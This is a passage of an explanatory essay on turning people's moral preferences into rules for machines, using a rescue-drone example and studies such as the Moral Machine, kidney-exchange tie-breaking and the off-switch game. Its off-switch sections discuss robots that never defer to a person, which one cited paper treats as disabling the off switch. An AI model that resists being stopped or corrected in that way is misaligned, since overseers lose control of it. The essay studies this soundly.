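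The Borda count avoids such circles by giving each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. But dropping losing options can change which option wins. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be adapted to buildings. Half the voters rank five buildings X, U, V, Y, W, and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. For every two voters, one from each half, X gets six points and Y gets five, so the drone heads for X. If it then learns that U and V are empty and the service recounts without them, Y wins by three points to two and the drone turns round, although no voter has changed their mind about X or Y.

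An averaged formula avoids both problems because it gives each building a single score. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a program first averages everyone's preferences into one model of a standard kind, the highest-scoring option is a winner under all the common voting rules. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the averaging has already settled people's disagreements.

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue worked with researchers on a system that keeps a separate model of each voter's views. According to Procaccia, the voters were eight recipients of donated food, six donors, six volunteers and three employees. A program learned each person's views on who should get a donation, then combined the models' rankings with a Borda count to advise the staff. The researchers chose this rule because fitted models contain errors, which are unlikely to reverse two options in a Borda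 ranking. Many of the voters answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to collect moral preferences for a machine. It used a website to gather 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session showed 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes had failed. The visitor chose whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

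Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When the car had to kill either a young character or an old one, they spared the young one about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the old one. They had weaker preferences for sparing athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one of Latin American countries and places with French influence. A worldwide average would hide this difference, even with millions of answers.

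Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of the comparisons, from 1,303,778 visitors, to build a system that could choose for a car. They fitted a weighted sum of 23 features to each visitor's answers and averaged the weights across visitors. In a dilemma that neither technical precautions nor the law had resolved, the car would pick the option with the highest average score.

To test the averaging, the researchers compared its choices with those of a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so averaging was a good shortcut for voting on this data. The methods are more likely to disagree when a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else, like the public in the two-building example.

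The test doesn't show that the individual models were accurate. Visitors made about 14 comparisons each, too few to determine 23 weights. With so few answers, a formula can usually match all of a visitor's choices, and increasing the weights then keeps improving the measured fit. The size of the weights therefore depends partly on when the fitting program stops. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few. In their simulations with 20 features, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right group decision 74.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for 100.

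### A rule against ranking victims

A German government commission had already rejected one of the public's strongest preferences. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way, because such choices depend on the situation. In August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

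Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car kills children to save others. They don't claim that policymakers must follow the public. The likely backlash is a good reason to prepare an explanation, but it doesn't show that a rule giving children no priority is wrong.

If the ban on age applied to the drone, the two-building case would not need a vote, because all three parties' formulas favour A once the weight for a child's presence is removed. The choice of features can therefore matter more than the method of combining weights.

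However, the commission wrote its rules for cars. A car that swerves into an old man kills him, whereas a drone that flies to a child rather than to him leaves him in a fire it didn't start. Someone could consistently forbid the car to consider age and allow the drone to. But Germany's short-lived intensive-care law barred doctors from considering age when choosing whom to help, so the German parliament didn't draw that distinction.

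### Who answered, and what an average can correct

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and most were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so a simple average over people would give the country with the most respondents more than 4,000 times the influence of the country with the fewest.

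Awad and colleagues offer some evidence that the results are still informative. Among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey about themselves, no difference in age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example, but the preference was stronger among women. A more balanced sample would therefore probably have shown preferences in the same directions, unless people who never visit such websites think very differently.

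But a drone needs to know how strong each preference is. The medic, the commander and the public all give a child's presence a positive weight, yet they disagree about where the drone should fly. The dilemmas also left out much of the uncertainty that makes rescue hard. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the car in them recognised every character and predicted every death with certainty. A drone over a burning building may have only a blurred heat image and a rough estimate of who will survive.

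A larger or more balanced sample also can't correct a prejudice that most people share. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Conitzer and co-authors that a group may judge better than any individual because personal moral mistakes cancel out. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues against this with the story of a crowd guessing the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close because the ox had a real weight and people erred in both directions. Moral views can't be checked against a measurement like that, and in parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma, so averaging their views would preserve the prejudice.

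Someone who thinks morality has right answers can still accept the objection. Even if there is a right answer about how to treat Roma, averaging people's views finds it only when their mistakes are independent. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* adds that even a utilitarian needn't approve of a car that maximises the scores fitted to Moral Machine answers, since those scores measure only what people prefer.

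### How a minority fares

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging treats a minority. In their model, there are two groups and everyone in a group has the same weights. All the weights have the same length, so nobody gains influence by answering more consistently. One might expect a minority of 30% to get its way in 30% of disputes, but it gets less. With two features, their model gives these results:

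| Share of all cases on which the groups agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| One-sixth | 13% |

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. If people answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate its views until the average exactly matches what it really wants, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute at any stable point, where neither group can gain by changing its answers. If the groups are close in size and almost opposite in their views, there may be no stable point.

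The three-party example shows that a small exaggeration may be enough to change the decision. The commander's honest weight for a child's presence is 0.8, and when the values are averaged the drone goes to B. If the commander answers as though the weight were 0.5, A comes out ahead by 0.03. Visitors to a website had little reason to exaggerate, but a commander who knows that the drone will use the answers has much more reason to.

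Real populations rarely split into two uniform groups. Someone may hold a minority view about children and a majority view about keeping promises, so losses may be spread more evenly than in the model. Feffer and colleagues reply that variation within groups doesn't simply remove the problem. They seem right about groups that differ from the majority on most questions, such as people in remote villages who disagree with city residents about distance, risk and who should wait.

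### Medians, lotteries and discussion

An alternative to averaging is to use the middle value of each weight. In the example, the middle values are 0.9 and 0.8, which happen to be the commander's own weights, so the drone flies to A. Exaggeration becomes less useful because making an extreme value more extreme doesn't change the middle value. But if there are two groups like those in Feffer's model, the middle value always belongs to the majority, and the minority never wins even when everyone is honest.

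A lottery treats the minority better. The service draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average and nobody benefits from lying about their preferences. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn. A new draw for each fire would also make the drone harder for its supervisor to predict. If the service drew only once a year, the drone could end up following a prejudiced person's preferences in every rescue that year.

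Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion, and cite researchers who argue that voting gives better results when people deliberate too. Some residents may have given the child a high weight because they assumed that adults could get out by themselves. The medic could explain that the survival estimates already account for this, and the residents might then lower the weight. A resident might also persuade the commander that a child's death harms a town in ways the number of survivors doesn't reflect. The medic may defer to the commander's rank, so each party should probably answer in private after the discussion. If they still disagree, they will need one of the other methods.

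### Experts choose the features, the public settles the rest

Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, later helped propose a smaller role for the public. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose that experts, such as ethicists and lawyers, decide which features may count. Where the experts can't agree on a trade-off, the public's majority view decides. A program then turns the majority's answers into rules that people can read. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that several researchers on driverless cars now favour combining lay intuitions with expert judgment.

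The researchers tried this on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, using about 15,500 responses from about 1,200 people. In each dilemma, one group was crossing legally and the other illegally. The majority spared the legal group in all 16, including eight in which that meant killing two people to save one. The researchers summarise this policy as "spare the legal".

An advantage of readable rules is that people can find mistakes in them, and the paper contains one such mistake. Its short summary of the public's view is a rule that doesn't require the car to spare people crossing legally, and that endorses both options in some dilemmas. The paper's working shows that the researchers derived this rule from invented answers they had used to demonstrate the method. Applied to the public's real answers, the method gives a rule that the car should spare people crossing legally if this kills at most one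 more person than the alternative. The limit is one because the groups in the dilemmas never differed by more than one person, so the rule gives no guidance on whether to kill ten jaywalkers to save one law-abiding pedestrian.

The proposal deals well with preferences that nearly every expert would reject, such as sparing executives before homeless people. It gives less protection to a minority that disagrees about a permitted feature, because the majority still decides. Awad and colleagues accept that relying fully on the public risks a tyranny of the majority, and recommend a nationally representative sample. They also acknowledge that the experts' choice of features can be biased and strongly affect the result. In the two-building case, experts who excluded age would have decided the outcome before anyone asked the public.

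### Keeping groups apart

Another approach is to allow more than one set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the earlier work on what values mean and how much each person cares about them. Their program sorts people into groups with similar priorities and learns a separate way of acting for each group.

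People compare pairs of action sequences on each value and overall. The program repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, then adjusts the weights and its shared definition of each value to fit the answers better. As the program learns how to act, people also compare examples of its behaviour, so that it can correct errors in the situations its policies lead to. The scoring favours accurate predictions and discourages groups that are nearly the same.

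One test used 15 simulated firefighters, each with one of five sets of weights for professionalism and for saving lives at all costs. Over ten runs, the program found four groups eight times and five groups twice. It predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences in new comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an existing method that usually found only two or three groups. In a driving test with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, the program found between four and six groups and predicted 90.8% of their preferences.

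The program usually found fewer groups than there were sets of weights, so it must have put people with different priorities in the same group. A small group with unusual views could be absorbed into a larger one in the same way. Like the earlier method, this one assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. Neither test involved real people.

Even if the groups are accurate, someone has to decide which group's policy the drone should follow. Suppose a program puts the public in one group and the medic and the commander in another, whose average weights are 0.95 and 0.55. The result is a tie if each group gets one vote, but A wins if each party gets one. Averaging the two groups' weights favours B by 0.41, a much larger margin than before, because the two professionals now count as one. How a program draws the groups can therefore change how much power each party has.

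Separate policies work best where the groups live apart. An island and a city could each set priorities for their own drones without having to accept the other's. Separate policies don't resolve the conflict when both groups live on the same street and share one drone, because it can fly to only one building.

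## How learned values limit what the rescuer does

Once a fire service has settled on one set of weights, it still has to decide how much power those weights have over the drone. A preference for saving children could shift every decision a little, or it could count only when two rescues are otherwise equal. A learned value can play at least five roles:

| Role | What the value does | Example |
|---|---|---|
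| Term in the score | Competes with everything else in the score | A child's presence counts as 0.3 of an expected survivor |
| Tie-breaker | Decides between options that are equal on a more important measure | With equal expected survivors, the drone goes to the child |
| Hard constraint | Excludes an option whatever its benefits | The drone never crosses an airport's approach path |
| Ground for leaving an assigned task | Lets the machine depart from its orders | The drone stops for a drowning man on its way to someone else |
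| Trigger for deferral | Hands the decision back to a human | The drone asks an officer before it passes a victim by |

People's answers to a survey about two buildings don't show which of these roles they want their preferences to have.

### The route through forbidden airspace

The medic's weights gave building A a score of 3.0 and building B a score of 2.1. Suppose the only quick route to A now crosses forbidden airspace near an airport. The builders can either subtract a penalty from A's score or ban the route.

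| Treatment of the airspace | Score of A | Score of B | Drone flies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.0 | 2.1 | A |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | A |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | B |
| Ban | Excluded | 2.1 | B |

With these numbers, the larger penalty and the ban have the same result. But if A held one more adult with a 60% chance of rescue, A's score after the larger penalty would rise to 2.6, and the drone would go there. Under the ban, the drone would stay away from A even if 100 people were inside and everyone in B had already escaped.

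A penalty suits a rule that protects the drone itself, since a lost drone has a price. A ban is easier to defend when the rule protects people who never agreed to the risk, such as the passengers on a landing plane. But the ban should apply only when there are planes to protect, so that the drone can enter the area after the airport has closed. The builders also have to specify how likely the drone must be to cross the line before the ban rules out a flight. If a gust of wind has a one in 1,000 chance of pushing the drone over the line, a strict ban would keep it away from half the town. Any looser limit would again trade the passengers' safety against the rescue, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

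Builders can't learn a ban just by fitting weights to choices. Suppose the medic stays out of the forbidden airspace in all 40 test cases, but crossing it would never have saved more than five expected survivors. Those choices fit a penalty of 10 survivors about as well as a penalty of 100 or an absolute ban. A drone with a penalty of 10 would cross to save 20 people, and nobody would know whether the medic would approve. The builders would have to ask the medic directly whether any number of lives would justify crossing.

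### Breaking ties between patients

Kidney exchanges are the best-studied case of using learned values to break ties. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and larger groups can swap in a circle. A program looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets allow the same number, and the program has to pick one.

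Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, let public preferences decide only between such sets. They asked 289 online workers to choose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). These features make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and each worker judged every pair. A Bradley–Terry model turned the answers into a score for each kind of patient, and the program then used the scores in two steps:

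1. Find the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores.
2. Among the sets of swaps with that number, choose the one whose patients have the highest total score.

If one set of swaps allows three transplants and another allows two, the program chooses the three, however low those patients score. The researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores for that choice because the survey had only compared one patient with one other. It contained no information about whether two young light drinkers should come before three old heavy drinkers. Builders of rescue drones could likewise use learned weights only for the kinds of trade-off that people judged.

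Tie-breaking had large effects in five-year simulations of matching. The program matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. But the scores made young, healthy light drinkers nearly twice as likely to find a match as old heavy drinkers with a history of cancer, whereas every kind of patient had about the same chance without them. Almost all the change affected patients who were already hard to match, such as those with blood type O, because the others usually found a kidney anyway.

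The size of the scores made almost no difference. Freedman and her co-authors replaced them with eight nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and got very similar matches. A tie-breaker therefore turns even a weak preference into a fixed ranking. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that the method always saves one kind of patient over another. If two healthy 30-year-olds tie and one drinks heavily, the heavy drinker always loses, although the fitted scores imply that about 9% of answers would favour that patient. A lottery weighted by the scores would sometimes choose the heavy drinker.

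Applying this method to a drone raises a problem that kidney exchanges don't have. Transplants come in whole numbers and often tie exactly, but expected survivors almost never do. The builders would have to choose a margin, for example by treating buildings as tied if they are within 0.2 expected survivors of each other. That can lead to circles:

| Building | Expected survivors | Children |
|---|---|---|
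| X | 3.0 | 0 |
| Y | 2.85 | 1 |
| Z | 2.7 | 2 |

If ties go to the building with more children, Y beats X and Z beats Y, but X beats Z because the gap between them is too wide to count as a tie. The builders could avoid this cycle by comparing every building only with X, which ranks highest before ties are broken. The drone would then go to Y. But if X turned out to be empty, the drone would switch from Y to Z.

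### Leaving the assigned victim

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested five rule sets on 1,000 simulated rescues, and the results show what happens when values can justify leaving an assigned task. Each map had 400 squares, and the vehicle could carry two people. It set out for the victim its user had assigned. Three of the rule sets allowed it to stop for someone else, and under those it looked for other victims within five squares before each move.

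| Design | When it stops for another victim |
|---|---|
| Amoral | Never |
| Deontic | Never, and it avoids hazard zones on the way |
| Utilitarian | When picking up the victim raises its utility score |
| Utilitarian-deontic | When this raises the score and the victim is outside the hazard zones |
| Dutiful | When both those conditions hold and it can still reach the assigned victim in time, at most once per mission |

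In the paper's example, the user sends the vehicle to rescue John, and Sheila is close to the route. The utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic vehicles turn aside for Sheila, and John's time runs out. The dutiful vehicle passes Sheila, picks up John and then has time to pick up a third victim, Max.

When crossing a hazard zone took no extra time, the dutiful design rescued the assigned victim on 81.1% of maps, against 50.7% for the utilitarian-deontic design. It also saved more victims per map (1.540 against 1.361). That count includes the assigned victim, so over 1,000 maps the dutiful design saved 304 more assigned victims and 125 fewer others. It probably saved more overall because a vehicle that turns aside for too long still drives on to the assigned victim and wastes the trip.

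The dutiful design treats both the commitment and the no-entry rule as hard constraints, and each has a worrying consequence. If stopping would doom the assigned victim, the vehicle must drive past other people it could save, however many there are. As the paper words the condition, the vehicle must also drive past people it could help when the assigned victim is already beyond saving. A better rule would release the vehicle from its commitment in that case.

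The no-entry rule probably leaves the people in the most danger without rescue. Five randomly placed hazard zones of 16 squares each cover about 18% of the map on average, allowing for overlap. On a similar share of maps, 19%, the assigned victim died because the dutiful vehicle avoided the zones, so most of those victims were probably inside one.

To replace these hand-written values with learned ones, elicitation would have to supply:

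- how much delay a rescue is worth
- whether a hazard zone calls for a penalty or a ban, and whom the rule protects
- how much risk to the assigned victim is acceptable for the sake of someone else
- when a commitment lapses

A survey about two buildings can't supply the last two, because it only covers where to send a drone that hasn't left yet. Researchers would need to ask volunteers about a drone already on its way. For example, it may be flying to a man with a 90% chance of rescue when it passes a woman in the water. Stopping would save her but cut his chance to 60%. By varying these figures, researchers could find out how much weight people give to the commitment and whether they ever treat it as absolute. The simulated vehicle had exact information about every deadline and never faced such odds.

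A robot could also let the people competing for its help judge each other's claims. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is guiding Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Both have already rated, from 1 to 5, how much priority a robot should give to various groups. Bob's ratings give Alice 8 points, 5 for her child and 3 for her hurry, and give him 4 for his age. Alice's ratings put her ahead 7 to 2. The robot therefore stays with Alice, and Bob can hardly object because his own ratings favor her. The law overrides these ratings, and if they don't produce an agreement, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served.

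Adding up ratings favours whoever belongs to the most categories, and people trapped in rubble can't fill in a profile. But a rescue service could ask residents in advance when a drone on its way to them should stop to help a stranger.

### When the machine should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine that is unsure what someone wants gains by asking. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best by a person's preferences but isn't certain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person approve or stop it.

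Suppose, for example, that the drone's model gives a 70% chance that the medic doesn't mind it crossing the forbidden airspace, in which case A beats B by 0.9. There is a 30% chance that the medic would subtract 2.4 for the crossing, in which case A loses by 1.5. If the drone flies to A without asking, its average gain over flying to B is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.18. If it asks and the medic always answers correctly, the medic stops the bad flights and the average rises to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

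| What the drone does | Average gain over flying to B |
|---|---|
| Flies to A without asking | 0.18 |
| Asks a medic who never errs | 0.63 |
| Asks a medic who errs one time in five | 0.41 |
| Asks a medic who errs half the time | 0.09 |

The case for asking fails when the person is too unreliable or the machine's estimate of what the person wants is already accurate. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, since the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well the car is doing it. A machine that is certain of a wrong estimate is more dangerous, because nothing prompts it to ask. Making the machine doubt everything doesn't solve this, because the researchers found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted became less useful, especially when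 it had many options.

Many of the fitted models described so far would never defer to a person. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy pairwise comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

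The Bradley–Terry model's 71% probability that the medic picks A describes how inconsistently the medic answers. It takes the weights as known, so it doesn't measure uncertainty about them. B wins if the weight for a child is above 1.2, so a drone has reason to ask about the two buildings if its estimate of that weight ranges from 0.1 to 1.5, but not if it sets the weight at exactly 0.3. Bayesian active learning already keeps a range of plausible weights, so builders could load that range into the drone instead of a single figure.

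Benavoli and colleagues interpret a robot's failure to defer as disabling its off switch, but a rescue drone can fly without asking permission and still obey an order to stop. Its builders can make that obedience a hard constraint.

Both papers also assume that the machine asks the person whose preferences it follows. If the drone's weights come from a survey of the town, an officer's reply shows what the officer wants, which may not be what the town wants. The officer may still know something the drone doesn't, such as that the airport has closed, so the drone should ask about facts as well as preferences and record which kind of answer it received.

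### When time is short or nobody answers

Asking takes time. If the fire lowers everyone's chance of rescue by five percentage points each minute, waiting one minute for the medic who errs one time in five reduces the expected number of survivors by about 0.19. That is slightly less than the 0.23 the drone gains by asking instead of flying straight to A, so asking is barely worthwhile. A two-minute wait reduces the expected number by about 0.39, so the drone should go without asking.

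Benavoli and colleagues found that this pattern holds in general. If sending messages causes some loss, a robot should defer only when it expects to gain more than it loses, and a robot with no uncertainty should never defer, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They advise people who value the off switch not to count their own messages to the robot as a loss. This is good advice for software, but in a fire people can die during the delay.

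Lost contact is worse because no answer will come. A robot that switches itself off in the off-switch game does no harm, but a drone that hovers over a burning building waiting for a signal lets people die. The builders therefore have to choose a default, which is a moral decision. Flying home protects bystanders but abandons the victims. Continuing with the last order may no longer make sense. The most defensible default is probably to obey every ban and let the learned weights decide the rest, since the bans protect people who can't object in time.

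A supervisor can also make some of the decisions before the mission. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir simulated a fire with four people inside and scored every action by hand on two values, professionalism and proximity (attention to the effect on the community). A program then found 50 protocols that could not be improved on one value without doing worse on the other. A human chooses among them.

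This gives the human as long as they need, but the two scores don't show what each protocol does. The protocol with the highest proximity score gets 0.74 for proximity and 0.48 for professionalism. It begins by evacuating someone while the equipment isn't ready and visibility is poor, which injures the firefighter under the simulation's rules. A cautious protocol that puts out the fire before evacuating anyone gets 0.12 for proximity and 0.83 for professionalism. A chief who saw only the scores might not realise that the first protocol hurts the crew and the second leaves people inside until the fire is out. The service should show the chief what each protocol does in a few typical fires.

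### Testing drones against stated values

Builders also need to check that the finished drone behaves as the stated values require. Simulated tests take a lot of resources, and most random ones are uninformative. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses tests much as active learning chooses questions. One model predicts the measurable results of a scenario, such as fire damage, and a second learns which results the stakeholders consider most important. The program then picks scenarios that should improve both models or score highly on the stakeholders' criterion.

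In one of the researchers' test cases, a simulated drone looks for fires and decides whether to spray them with a chemical retardant. The scenarios varied the locations of a museum, a petrol station, a food court and housing. GPT-4o took the place of the stakeholders and compared pairs of results. It was instructed to prioritise high chemical damage and a high risk that the fire would spread, so the program was in effect searching for bad outcomes. The program found higher-scoring scenarios than random testing or the other methods the researchers tried.

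This shows that the search works, but it shows little about whether a fire drone is ethical. The researchers wrote both the instructions and the formula that scored the results, so the test didn't include any resident's values. Although they call the case "fire rescue", none of its three measurements counts people. Parashar and colleagues also assume that stakeholders report their preferences truthfully and don't change them, but the kidney studies give reason to doubt that preferences stay the same.

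Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, scored a simulated military drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. They broke down five broad principles, including reliability and fairness, into 135 things a simulator can measure. For each, the test reports how difficult the conditions were, from 0 to 100, and a confidence figure, which is the share of checks the drone passed. The drone was good at recognising vehicles and people, and it usually completed its mission. But its confidence figure for not marking targets near civilian bystanders was low, even in easy conditions. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

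They noticed this because they looked at the bystander result separately. An average over all the checks would have treated a hard constraint as one more term in a score, so good object recognition could have made up for endangering civilians. The difficulty score can also mislead. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes two checks with difficulties of 30 and 80 and gets the lower score, 30. In the next run it fails the easier check, and its score rises to 80 while its confidence falls from 100% to 50%. A buyer who looked only at the difficulty score would think the drone had improved.

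Diller and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't show whether a physical kill switch works, so any drone that depends on a human to stop it also needs tests with real hardware.

### Operators who take the blame

When a machine defers to a human, that person makes the final decision and often takes the blame. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) reviews research on drone swarms in disasters and warns that operators can become a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the person nearest a machine who absorbs the blame for the failures of a much larger system.

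Putting a human in charge doesn't prevent this. Longo cites Sterz and co-authors, who say that effective oversight requires a person with the power to change the outcome, the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Suppose an officer watching 20 drones has ten seconds to approve a flight, and the screen shows only "Building A, 71%". The officer doesn't know that the route crosses forbidden airspace, and so lacks relevant information. If someone is jamming the radio link, the officer also lacks the power to change the outcome, but the mission log will still record that the officer pressed "approve".

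The information that reaches an operator may also be poor. In one experiment that Longo describes, a drone's estimates of people's heart rates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the readings. An operator who sees only a coloured marker can't tell a good reading from a bad one. One aerial triage system partly deals with this by using violet for people who appear to be dead, which leaves the question open until a medic can check. Its designers thought it wrong to declare a death from the air. RoboScout's map, by contrast, used black for the dead.

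Some systems measure an operator's mental workload, for example from brain activity, and give the drones more autonomy when it gets too high. This could prevent mistakes, but it takes decisions away from operators when they are busiest, and they may lose practice at making hard judgments. Having the drones ask more questions only partly solves this, because people who have to approve one request after another may start approving everything. Longo adds that operators can feel deep remorse over a death even when they followed every procedure and nobody holds them responsible.

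Longo recommends dividing responsibility by role, according to what each person could do. The officer answers only for what they could see and stop, and the people who set up the system answer for their own choices. If the drone crossed the forbidden airspace because the service had chosen a penalty of 0.5 instead of a ban, the service should answer for that choice. If the screen did not show the route, the engineers who designed it should answer. Investigators would need a log of what the screen showed, how long the officer had, and what the drone would have done without a reply to tell these cases apart.
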